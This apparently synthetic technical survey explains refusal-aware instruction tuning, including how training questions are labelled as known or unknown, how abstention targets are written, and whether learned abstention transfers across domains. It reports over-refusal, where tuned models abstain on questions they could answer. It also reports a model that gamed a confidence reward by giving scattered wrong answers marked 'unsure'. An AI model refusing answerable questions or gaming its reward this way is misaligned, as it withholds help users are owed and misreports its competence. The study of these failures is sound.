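# Refusal-aware instruction tuning, and how far learned abstention carries to new domains

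## Abstention, the knowledge boundary and what counts as a new domain

Refusal-aware instruction tuning trains a large language model to decline questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Developers start from questions with reference answers, check which ones the model already answers correctly, and train it further to answer those and to reply with something like "I don't know" to the rest. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name. It is an open question whether a model trained this way on history questions, for example, will also decline sensibly in medicine, or when a question makes no sense.

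Refusal-aware instruction tuning is meant to correct hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

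In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The film is real, but the researchers invented the character. The model correctly named no actress and wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall a character of that name. After the researchers shifted the numbers that the model computes at one of its 36 layers, it answered that the part was played by Emily Lacey, who does not exist either.

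The two cases involve different models, so they can't be used to tell which type of question is harder. The questions also differ in kind, because Kalai's birthday has a correct answer, which the model lacked, while nobody can name the actress who played Susie Trenton.

Models guess partly because of how they are trained and scored. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know one by memorising it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining text occur there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining scores. Zhang and colleagues partly blame ordinary training, in which a model sees only finished, correct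 answers, even to questions beyond its knowledge, and so learns to answer every time.

### Known, unknown and unanswerable questions

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a collection of 20 test datasets, counts any response that refrains from a direct answer, including "I don't know" and replies that express doubt or point out a flaw in the question. For refusal-aware tuning, it is enough to define abstention more narrowly, as declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because nobody could answer the question as it stands.

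A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it answers correctly from those it does not. A question is known for a model if the model answers it correctly before any abstention training, and unknown if a correct answer exists but the model gets it wrong. Kalai's birthday is an unknown question for DeepSeek-V3 but may well be a known one for another model. An unanswerable question is unanswerable for every model, because no one could determine the correct answer from what the asker supplies.

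The same division appears in the notation of Wen and colleagues, who group the reasons for abstaining by the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The function $a(x)$ rates how answerable a query $x$ is, regardless of the model. The function $c(x, y)$ rates the model's confidence in its response $y$, so it varies between models. The function $h$ rates how well the query and response fit human values. Each runs from 0 to 1. The system abstains completely if any of them is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. In between, the designer chooses a rule for combining them, such as a weighted average or a threshold. An unanswerable question has a low $a$, while an unknown question has a high $a$ and, ideally, a low $c$. The birthday case shows how this can go wrong. The date changed between attempts, as expected when confidence is low, but no single reply showed any sign of low confidence.

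The reason that a question has no answer is its ground of unanswerability. Five grounds matter most for the research on abstention.

- Something is missing from the question. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight.
- Something is missing from the supplied text. Wen and colleagues reprint a reading-comprehension item that asks who moved to Hollywood in 2004, next to a passage about a move to Holyrood.
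- The question concerns an invented entity. Itai and colleagues ask who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, a made-up title that takes the place of *Pride and Prejudice*.
- The question rests on a false premise. "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has no answer, because he won only one.
- The answer is known to nobody. Wen and colleagues cite a question about what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050.

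Kirichenko and colleagues' longer list also includes questions that depend on personal opinion and questions about events so recent that the model's training data may be out of date.

Questions about invented entities are hard to classify in any such scheme. Nobody can answer a question about *Starlight Reverie*, yet Itai and colleagues file it under the model's knowledge rather than the query. That choice has some merit, because a model without a search tool has no direct way to check whether a name is fictional or only rare. One of the survey's examples of a knowledge gap asks for the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a real but obscure person. For a model whose training text barely mentions him, the question closely resembles one about a fictional person. The Einstein question differs because its names are very familiar and only their combination is wrong. If abstention training teaches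 models to abstain when names are unfamiliar, it would probably extend to invented entities more easily than to false premises.

### Why safety refusals are a separate matter

The human-values heading covers requests for help with sexual exploitation and questions that treat the model as a person, such as whether it can promise to keep a secret. Declining a harmful request is a safety refusal. It can sound just like abstention, and Wen and colleagues use one word for both, but the grounds have little in common. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, call the grounds for abstention epistemic and those for safety refusal normative. They wrote matched prompts to isolate the difference. A request for somebody's phone number calls for abstention if the person is fictional, and for a safety refusal if the person is real and the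 number is sensitive.

In training data, unknown questions have to be labelled separately for each model, because abstaining becomes a mistake once a model has learned the answer. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model's knowledge, so annotators working to a fixed policy can label harmful requests once and reuse the labels for any model.

Safety refusal and abstention are less clearly separated inside the model. Son and colleagues found that both shift a model's internal state in largely the same direction, with features particular to each emerging mainly in the later layers. When they trained models on safety refusals first and abstention second, the models lost general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order did not cause this damage. The Susie Trenton case also suggests a link between the two, because the shift that produced "Emily Lacey"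 came from comparing harmful with harmless requests and had nothing to do with fictional people. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model's rate of abstention can change for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

### Fine-tuning, activations and probes

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it on a much smaller set of inputs paired with desired outputs, adjusting its weights to make those outputs more probable. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning in which the inputs are instructions or questions and the outputs are the responses a user would want. In refusal-aware instruction tuning, some of those outputs are abstentions or expressions of uncertainty.

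A model's activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token. The residual stream is a running total passed from layer to layer. Each layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream holds 2,560 numbers per token. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, usually the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a question is answerable.

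### Three kinds of new domain

Abstention labels have to be made separately for each model, because a question that a large model answers correctly may be unknown to a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues ran models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the training questions and marked as uncertain the ones that each model got wrong. No question set can cover every subject that people bring to a chatbot. If learned abstention carries over to new subjects, one modest set of questions might be enough. Otherwise, a developer has to label questions for each subject, and again for each new model.

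Larger models may not be better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no change in average abstention between Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. This result covers one model family from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

"Out of domain" can refer to three different changes between training and test, and what counts as carrying over depends on which one is meant. The mildest is a new subject area, with questions from the same source and in the same form. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions sorted by subject, and tested on the others.

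A new dataset or prompt format can change wording, length and difficulty all at once, and sometimes the task too, since choosing among four options is different from producing an answer unaided. Zhang and colleagues trained on a mix of five datasets and then tested on HaluEval, which was not among them. Such a test can expose a failure that a change of subject may miss, because training may have tied abstention to a surface feature of the training set, perhaps the phrasing of its harder questions, and that feature can disappear when the source changes. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they built the prompts for computing their directions and the prompts for testing them in the same way, and that they did not test other kinds of data.

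The largest shift is to questions that are unanswerable for a new reason. Zhang and colleagues trained on questions that all had answers, whether or not the model knew them. They then tested on FalseQA, which has questions with false premises, on NEC, which has questions about made-up concepts, and on the unanswerable part of SelfAware. It is not obvious that learning to abstain when the model doesn't know the answer should help it abstain when no answer exists. Even without special training, abstention varies a great deal with the material. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

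Papers do not always distinguish between kinds of new domain. *R-Tuning* uses "out-of-domain" for both the held-out MMLU subjects and HaluEval, although HaluEval is clearly the harder test.

### A signal about knowledge, or general reluctance

If a tuned model abstains on most of the questions it cannot answer in a subject it never trained on, one explanation is that it already had an internal signal that tracks whether it can answer, and that training connected this signal to the words "I don't know". If the signal works for every subject, abstention would carry over without further training. There is some evidence for such signals. *Do I Know This Entity?* identifies directions in a language model's internal representations that indicate whether it can recall facts about an athlete or a film. It also reports that steering along these directions can make a model refuse questions about entities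 it knows or invent attributes for entities it does not.

Alternatively, training on many abstentions may have caused a blanket refusal increase, making the model more likely to abstain on all questions, answerable or not. The model would then abstain on unknown questions in the new subject because it abstains on a great many questions of any kind. It would also over-refuse, that is, abstain on questions it could have answered correctly. Wen and colleagues cite two groups who found that fine-tuning on abstention data makes models more conservative and raises the number of mistaken refusals. In the extreme case, which Kalai and colleagues mention, a model outputs "I don't know" to everything. Such a model never hallucinates, and it would get full marks on any test made up entirely of unanswerable questions.

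How a model treats questions it used to answer correctly helps show whether it has learned to recognize what it doesn't know or has only become more likely to abstain in general. If a new subject has 100 unknown and 100 known questions, a model that abstains on 70 of the unknown ones and 5 of the known ones must be using something that distinguishes them. A model that abstains on 70 and 65 has mostly become more likely to abstain on any question. Reporting only the 70 abstentions on unknown questions would not distinguish these cases. Mixtures are also possible, and probably common. When Itai and colleagues added their abstention directions to Qwen3-4B, abstention rose on ambiguous questions and questions about fictional entities, as intended, but also on the matched questions that the model should have answered.

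This is why published conclusions about transfer can conflict without anyone having made an error. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. Wen and colleagues contrast this with an appendix by Feng and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning for abstention struggles to generalise across domains and models. Both claims are hard to weigh without knowing how the tuned models responded to questions they could have answered.

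## Finding out which training questions the model can answer

Before abstention training, developers have to determine which training questions the model can already answer. Nobody can read this directly off the model's weights, so developers usually ask the model the questions and check its answers. Published procedures differ mainly in how many answers they collect and in how they treat questions the model gets right only some of the time.

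### One answer per question

R-Tuning uses the simplest rule. Zhang and colleagues took one answer per training question and put the question in a "certain" set, $D_1$, if the answer matched the reference, and otherwise in an "uncertain" set, $D_0$. They counted an answer to an open question as correct if its first few tokens contained the reference answer, because they could not control the model's exact wording. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's most probable option as its answer.

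This requires one short generation and one reference answer per question. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the split picks out harder questions. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that played no part in the sorting, each question five times. Its answers varied more on the uncertain set than on the certain set in 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and model size. The uncertain questions therefore seem to be harder in general, but this is only weak evidence that the split matches what a particular small model knows, since GPT-3.5 had different training.

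### Ten answers and no reference

The same paper includes a variant, R-Tuning-U, which sorts questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. The entropy of the ten answers measures how much they disagree:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

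Here $p_j$ is the share of the ten samples that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Zhang and colleagues ranked the questions by entropy and called the top half uncertain. They still used the reference answers in the training text, so only the sorting can be done without them.

The cut at one half is arbitrary and can be far off. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 82% of SciQ, a set of science exam questions, but only 6% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Even with a perfect ranking, cutting at one half would put 32% of the SciQ questions and 44% of the SimpleQA questions in the wrong set.

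Plain entropy also treats "Paris" and "the city of Paris" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, object that even this gives the whole question a single score. If seven of ten answers agree, those seven deserve more confidence than the other three. Their method scores each sampled answer separately. Training rewards the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least half of the samples share its meaning, and "unsure" if fewer do. When An and Xu removed a separate reward for correct answers, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

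*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) scores each question by the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of a single answer, which requires neither reference answers nor repeated sampling. Questions with a low average get "I'm not sure" as their training target, and the others keep the model's own answer. The average separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. This means that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 73% to 86% of the time.

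### Ten answers checked against a reference

With both repeated sampling and reference answers, a developer can count how often the model is right. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) do this in the labelling step of CASAL, a method that trains one layer of a model to reproduce the effect of a steering vector. They sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. A question is known if at least seven answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They drop questions with four, five or six correct answers. (A sentence in the paper's main text gives another rule for unknown questions, but it conflicts with the algorithm and the appendix.)

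Few questions seem to fall in the middle, judging by the counts that Yang and colleagues publish for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The rule dropped about 7% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, about 5% of PopQA, and about 3% of a set of questions about songs, films, cities and athletes. After training, accuracy on known questions stayed above 77% and the hallucination rate below 8% at every threshold they tried from 3 to 8. A threshold of 5 or lower drops nothing, since every question then has enough correct or enough wrong answers to get a label. Yang and colleagues chose 7 because thresholds of 5 and 6 separated known from unknown questions less cleanly, and very strict thresholds left too little training data.

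Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a stricter rule in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*. They also collect ten answers per question, but by default treat a question as known only if all ten are correct. Every other question gets an "I don't know" target, even one the model answers correctly nine times out of ten.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers each of four questions ten times and gets 10, 7, 4 and 0 answers right. The table gives the label for each question under each rule. The entropy rule has two columns because its labels depend on whether the wrong answers agree with one another. It labels the half of the questions with the higher entropy as unknown.

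| Correct out of 10 | One sampled answer | Entropy, wrong answers all different | Entropy, wrong answers all the same | Known only if 10 of 10 correct | Seven-of-ten rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | known | 0.00, known | 0.00, known | known | known |
| 7 | known (70%) or unknown (30%) | 0.94, known | 0.61, unknown | unknown | known |
| 4 | known (40%) or unknown (60%) | 1.75, unknown | 0.67, unknown | unknown | dropped |
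| 0 | unknown | 2.30, unknown | 0.00, known | unknown | unknown |

If the ten samples reflect the model's real success rate, labeling from a single answer gives the question with seven correct answers a 30% chance of ending up in the uncertain set, and the one with four correct answers a 40% chance of ending up in the certain set. Sampling ten answers makes such errors much rarer. The seven-of-ten rule marks a question with a true success rate of 70% as unknown only about 1% of the time. At a true rate of 40%, it marks the question as known about 5% of the time and most often drops it.

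A developer can also set the temperature to zero, so that the model gives the same answer every time. This makes the label repeatable but not necessarily better. In the case with four correct answers and six different wrong ones, the model would probably give the correct answer because it is the most common, and the question would count as known.

The entropy columns show a more serious problem. The entropy rule sorts the questions sensibly when the wrong answers all differ. But when the wrong answers are all the same, it puts the question the model never gets right in the certain set and the one it gets right seven times out of ten in the uncertain set.

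### Where the labels go wrong

Lucky guesses are most common in multiple choice. On MMLU, a model that guesses at random among the four options scores 25%. Before Zhang and colleagues trained it, OpenLLaMA-3B, their smallest model, scored 21% on test questions from the subjects they used for training, so it probably guessed most of the answers in its certain set. LLaMA-13B scored 41%. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it knew about 22% of them and got another 20% right by luck, so nearly half of its certain set would be lucky guesses.

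Repeated sampling removes most lucky guesses on four-option questions if the model's guesses vary between samples. A model guessing at random has less than a 1% chance of getting at least seven of ten samples right. Sampling doesn't help if the model always picks the same option when it doesn't know the answer, because that option will be correct on about a quarter of such questions, and all ten samples will then be correct.

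Labels can also be wrong because the answer key is incomplete. An and colleagues had two judge models mark the same answers and found that the judges agreed less on SciQ than on the other test sets. Some SciQ questions have several valid answers, but the dataset lists only one. If a model gave another valid answer, the question would be labeled "unknown" even though the model knows the answer.

Consistent false beliefs are the opposite problem to lucky guesses. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples. Comparing the answers with a reference detects the error, but measuring their agreement with each other doesn't. If questions are sorted by agreement, the harm depends on the training target. R-Tuning-U would pair the reference answer with "I am sure", which trains the model to claim confidence in a fact it didn't know. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations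 for Free?* keeps the model's own answer for high-confidence questions, which would reinforce the misconception.

A model can make confident errors even when it knows the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations in one prompt setting were above the paper's certainty threshold, and some of the confident errors also had low semantic entropy. Across several models, prompts and measures of certainty, *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of hallucinations on questions the models knew the answers to. Checking answers against a reference doesn't solve this either, because the question would be labeled unknown and the model would be trained to abstain on something it could answer under a different prompt. *HACK* also found many correct answers with low certainty, which a confidence threshold would turn into abstentions.

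Finally, labels become outdated when the model changes. An and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B answered 66% of the TriviaQA training questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 55%, so the two models must have different labels on at least 11% of the questions (more than 9,800). Labels can also become outdated during training. R-Tuning's main version includes the reference answer even for uncertain questions, so the model may learn an answer while learning to say it is unsure of it. Later methods try to reduce such conflicts.

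### Labelling from the model's activations

An and colleagues argue that much of the noise comes from a "gray zone" of questions that produce much the same activations whether the model answers correctly or not. Their method, GeoDe (geometric denoising), trains a probe to predict whether the model can answer a question and discards the questions for which the probe's prediction is uncertain.

1. The model answers 10,000 training questions, and the researchers split them into known and unknown according to whether the answer was correct.
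2. For each question, they take the activations $x$ at the model's final layer and train a logistic regression, $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, to predict which group the question belongs to. The points where $w^\top x + b = 0$ form a hyperplane, a flat boundary between predicted known and predicted unknown questions.
3. For each of the remaining 77,600 or so training questions, they compute the signed distance to that boundary, $d(x) = (w^\top x + b)/\lVert w \rVert$.
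4. They keep the 25% of questions that lie furthest from the boundary on either side, which is about 19,400 questions.
5. Questions with a positive distance keep their reference answer. Those with a negative distance get "I don't know" as the target, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

The researchers tested reading the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything, and at the last token of its answer.

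To check that distance matters, An and colleagues sorted the training questions into ten groups by distance from the boundary. In the nearest group, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The probe's accuracy rose steadily with distance.

Their main measure is a reliability score, the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions correctly and one for abstaining on unknown questions. A model that abstains on everything therefore scores zero. The table gives the scores for the version that reads the last token of the question. The researchers trained only on TriviaQA, so the other three test sets are out of domain. Natural Questions contains queries people typed into a search engine.

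| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt allowing "I don't know" | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, probe labels, nothing discarded | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt allowing "I don't know" | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
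| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe labels, nothing discarded | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe beats R-Tuning by 2 to 3 points on TriviaQA for both models. Out of domain, the gain is about 5 points for Llama 3 and 0.5 to 3 points for Qwen3. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the paper's table does not show how much the runs varied, so the smallest differences may be noise. GeoDe scored slightly below R-Tuning on Natural Questions for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

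Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding questions. Using the probe's labels for the whole pool did not reliably beat R-Tuning, and with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA it did worse. An and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on equal-sized groups of questions at different distances from the boundary. Reliability on TriviaQA was 77.6 for the furthest group, 74.6 for the middle group and 73.2 for the nearest. They predicted this order, but the gap is modest given how close to guesswork the nearest labels are. Label noise near the boundary therefore lowers reliability by only a few points, so it is hard to call it the "core performance bottleneck", as the paper does.

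Keeping fewer questions helps only up to a point. On TriviaQA, reliability fell to 68.1 when the researchers kept only 6.25% of the pool and to 75.4 when they kept 75%. On SciQ, keeping 12.5% worked better than keeping 25%.

GeoDe compares less favorably with repeated sampling. An and colleagues built a variant of R-Tuning that keeps only questions for which all ten sampled answers were correct or all ten were wrong. It scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions. They call it inferior to GeoDe, which is true for the version of GeoDe that reads the end of the question. The version that reads the end of the answer scored 75.6 and 60.0, slightly worse than the variant on TriviaQA and level with it on Natural Questions.

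The researchers also tested the models on questions accompanied by a retrieved passage that contained the answer. Here, a question counted as "unknown" if the untrained model got it wrong even with the passage. With the probe at the end of the answer, GeoDe had a reliability of 69.3, against 63.7 for R-Tuning. It answered 9% of the questions wrongly, compared with 29% for the untrained model, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 71% to 56%. With the probe at the end of the question, GeoDe's reliability was 61.8, below R-Tuning's.

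On three sets of unanswerable questions, GeoDe made little difference to Llama 3, which already abstained on more than 90% of them after R-Tuning. GeoDe raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 78% to 94% on questions about invented entities, but the rate stayed at about 68% on questions with false premises. An and colleagues suggest that familiar names give the model an "illusion of knowledge". They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and no tasks with long answers.

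### Which procedure to use

Checking one answer against a reference is a reasonable default for open questions, where lucky guesses are rare. An and Xu trained models on ParaRel, a set of questions about factual relations, using labels based on correctness, entropy or semantic entropy. On ParaRel, correctness labels gave the highest reliability for both models. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they scored 82.7, against 76.5 for semantic entropy and 70.1 for entropy. On three other datasets, no type of label was consistently best, and scores were at least 19 points lower than on ParaRel with every type, so better labels alone did not make the abstention carry over.

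Entropy is useful mainly when reference answers are unavailable or expensive, as with questions about a company's own documents. Zhang and colleagues compared the two R-Tuning variants by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are also its correct ones. Entropy labels did better in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU. This may be partly because MMLU questions have four options, so a model that doesn't know the answer can easily repeat the same wrong letter.

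Checking ten answers per question protects best against chance but takes ten times as much generation as checking one. The threshold for counting a question as known also affects how often the tuned model abstains, because it changes the mix of training targets. When An and colleagues held the training set at 20,000 questions and raised the share of known ones, the model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. A rule that requires ten correct answers out of ten produces more "I don't know" targets than a seven-of-ten rule, and so probably more over-refusal.

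The probe can take less compute than repeated sampling. Sampling ten answers per question for the TriviaQA training set requires about 876,000 generated answers, while GeoDe's question-token version needs 10,000, plus one pass through the model for each remaining question. But this version requires access to the model's activations and discards three quarters of the question pool. A developer with few questions to spare would probably do better to sample repeatedly and drop only the questions with mixed results.

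## Writing refusal targets and fine-tuning: the R-Tuning recipe

After sorting the training questions into known and unknown, a developer has to choose a target reply for each one. Known questions can keep their reference answers. The target for unknown questions is harder to choose, and depends on how a model is affected by training on answers it didn't know.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning teach guessing?

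R-Tuning is based on the claim that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess because it supplies an answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues did not test this claim separately.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They cite versions of it going back to a 2021 post by Leo Gao on the AI Alignment Forum. They collected 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown only if all 170 were wrong. Then they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

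The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm when the researchers stopped training at the point of best accuracy on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the unknown facts, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped roughly in proportion to how many there were. When half the training set was unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. It also fell, by less, on seven kinds of fact that the researchers had kept out of training. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers not grounded in what it knew.

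The measurement doesn't fully support that reading. A model that starts guessing on questions it can't answer loses no accuracy, because it would have got them wrong anyway. Lower accuracy means that the model now misses questions it used to answer correctly.

To find the cause of that loss, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first reproduced it in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones, but stayed level when the training set contained only known facts. They then trained a model on invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the loss came from a general habit of guessing, both kinds should reduce accuracy equally. With a million invented facts, accuracy on held-out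 facts fell by 39 points for the name-like places and by at most 4 for the codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old facts about similar-looking things.

This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' explanation but has little effect on R-Tuning's claim, which is about questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model previously got right.

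In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested those directly with Llama 2 7B. In one experiment on MMLU, the correct option on every unfamiliar training question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the tuned model then drifted towards choosing B and C half the time each. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", the reply that would do best on average across the unfamiliar training questions if the model ignored their content.

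They also trained three versions of the model on TriviaQA. As the test questions became less familiar, the version trained only on reference answers gave more wrong answers, while the version trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often. The third version had as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity, and it abstained at the same rate whether or not it could answer. This is the best evidence in the literature for sorting the questions by familiarity first, since the same number of misplaced targets did not teach the model the limits of its knowledge.

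The effect is less clear in long answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) varied the share of known claims in the target responses for Qwen3-4B, keeping the number of refusals in the training set at 302. When all the target claims that depended on factual knowledge were known, evidence supported 52% of the claims in the model's short biographies, compared with 39% when none or half were known. The model also declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 when none were known and 13 when half were, so part of the gain in accuracy came from answering less.

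Their full method, which rewrites each target to leave out claims the model can't reliably recall, also raised abstention on questions with invented nouns from 51% to 79%. On the matching answerable questions, the precision figures imply that abstention rose from about 24% to 47%, so most of the increase was a general rise in abstention, whether or not the question was answerable. A lighter remedy, from *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is to add a small number of known examples late in training.

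### Padding and replacement

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of writing the targets. One of their sample questions is about the field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in. The reference answer is physics, but a model they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way answered "Music".

| Method | Target if the untrained model was right | Target if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Physics | Physics |
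| Padding | Physics, then the confidence question, then "I am sure" | Physics, then the confidence question, then "I am unsure" |
| Replacement | Physics | "The answer is unknown", or one of 15 similar phrases |

The confidence question is always "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" Padding is the paper's main method, and replacement appears in the appendix as R-Tuning-R.

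Padding teaches the model to answer every question and then rate itself. This means training on reference answers that the model did not know, even though the argument for the method is that such training should be avoided. The harm is probably small, because Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments unknown facts did damage only after many passes. Padding is riskier with longer training. Kaplan and colleagues found that updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, can limit this risk. The model learned the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on held-out facts was 93% instead of 78%.

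Padding also trains the model on text that differs from what it produces in use. In the training text, "I am unsure" always follows the reference answer, which is correct. In use, it follows the model's own answer, which is often wrong. The model gets no practice in recognising wrong answers, so it probably learns to rate the question rather than its own reply.

Replacement teaches the model to abstain instead of answering, and never trains it on an answer it didn't know. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because replacement discards the reference answers to the unknown questions, and because a model that either answers or abstains produces no confidence score for ranking its answers.

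Gekhman and colleagues ran a version of replacement on their half-unknown training set, with "I don't know" as the only abstention. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and no longer fell with longer training. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell from 43% to about 36%, while the share it got wrong fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

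The wording of the abstentions matters too. Zhang and colleagues took their 16 phrases from the work that introduced SelfAware, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions, and most of the phrases describe the state of human knowledge. "It is impossible to know" and "There is much debate" are reasonable replies to a question about the distant future, but they are false as replies about DuBridge, whose field is on record. Only "I'm not sure" clearly describes the model's own ignorance. A model trained on the whole list learns to treat gaps in human knowledge and gaps in its own knowledge as the same thing. This may help it abstain on unanswerable questions, but it would mislead a user who could have looked up the answer.

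Zhang and colleagues also tried a compromise in which, after a first stage of replacement training, they computed the loss against either the reference answer or the abstention, whichever was closer to the model's output. On ParaRel, the 13-billion-parameter model then answered slightly more questions with slightly higher accuracy. The smallest model became more accurate but answered 27% of the questions instead of 45%.

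Both formats are still in use. An and Xu ran R-Tuning with replacement, using "I don't know" as the target, but their own method puts a "sure" or "unsure" mark after an answer, much as padding does. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* also uses replacement for its R-Tuning-style baseline. Scores for "R-Tuning" in later papers may therefore come from the replacement variant in the appendix.

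### Training and reading off the confidence

The training itself is standard supervised fine-tuning. The loss counts only the tokens of the answer and of the statement of confidence:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $A$ is the set of positions that count toward the loss. The question serves only as context. With padding, the targets for known and unknown questions differ only in their last word, so the model learns about confidence from a single word per question.

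Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models from 2023, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. They made one pass through the data, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and four questions per update. The training sets had only 5,575 questions from ParaRel and 2,448 from MMLU, so training took roughly 1,400 and 600 updates, respectively.

A padded model needs two steps to produce an answer with a confidence score.

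1. The model receives the question and generates its answer.
2. The software appends the confidence question and the words "I am", and reads the probability that the model gives to "sure" as the next word.

The final score is a weighted combination of that probability and the probability of the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't give the weights in the paper, although every ranking of R-Tuning's answers depends on them. A developer also has to choose a threshold score below which the system withholds the answer.

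### Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer

For replacement models, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on "willingly answered" questions, the share of answered questions that the model got right. On in-domain ParaRel questions, LLaMA-13B scored 87.1% after replacement training, against 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU the figures were 57.5% and 43.0%.

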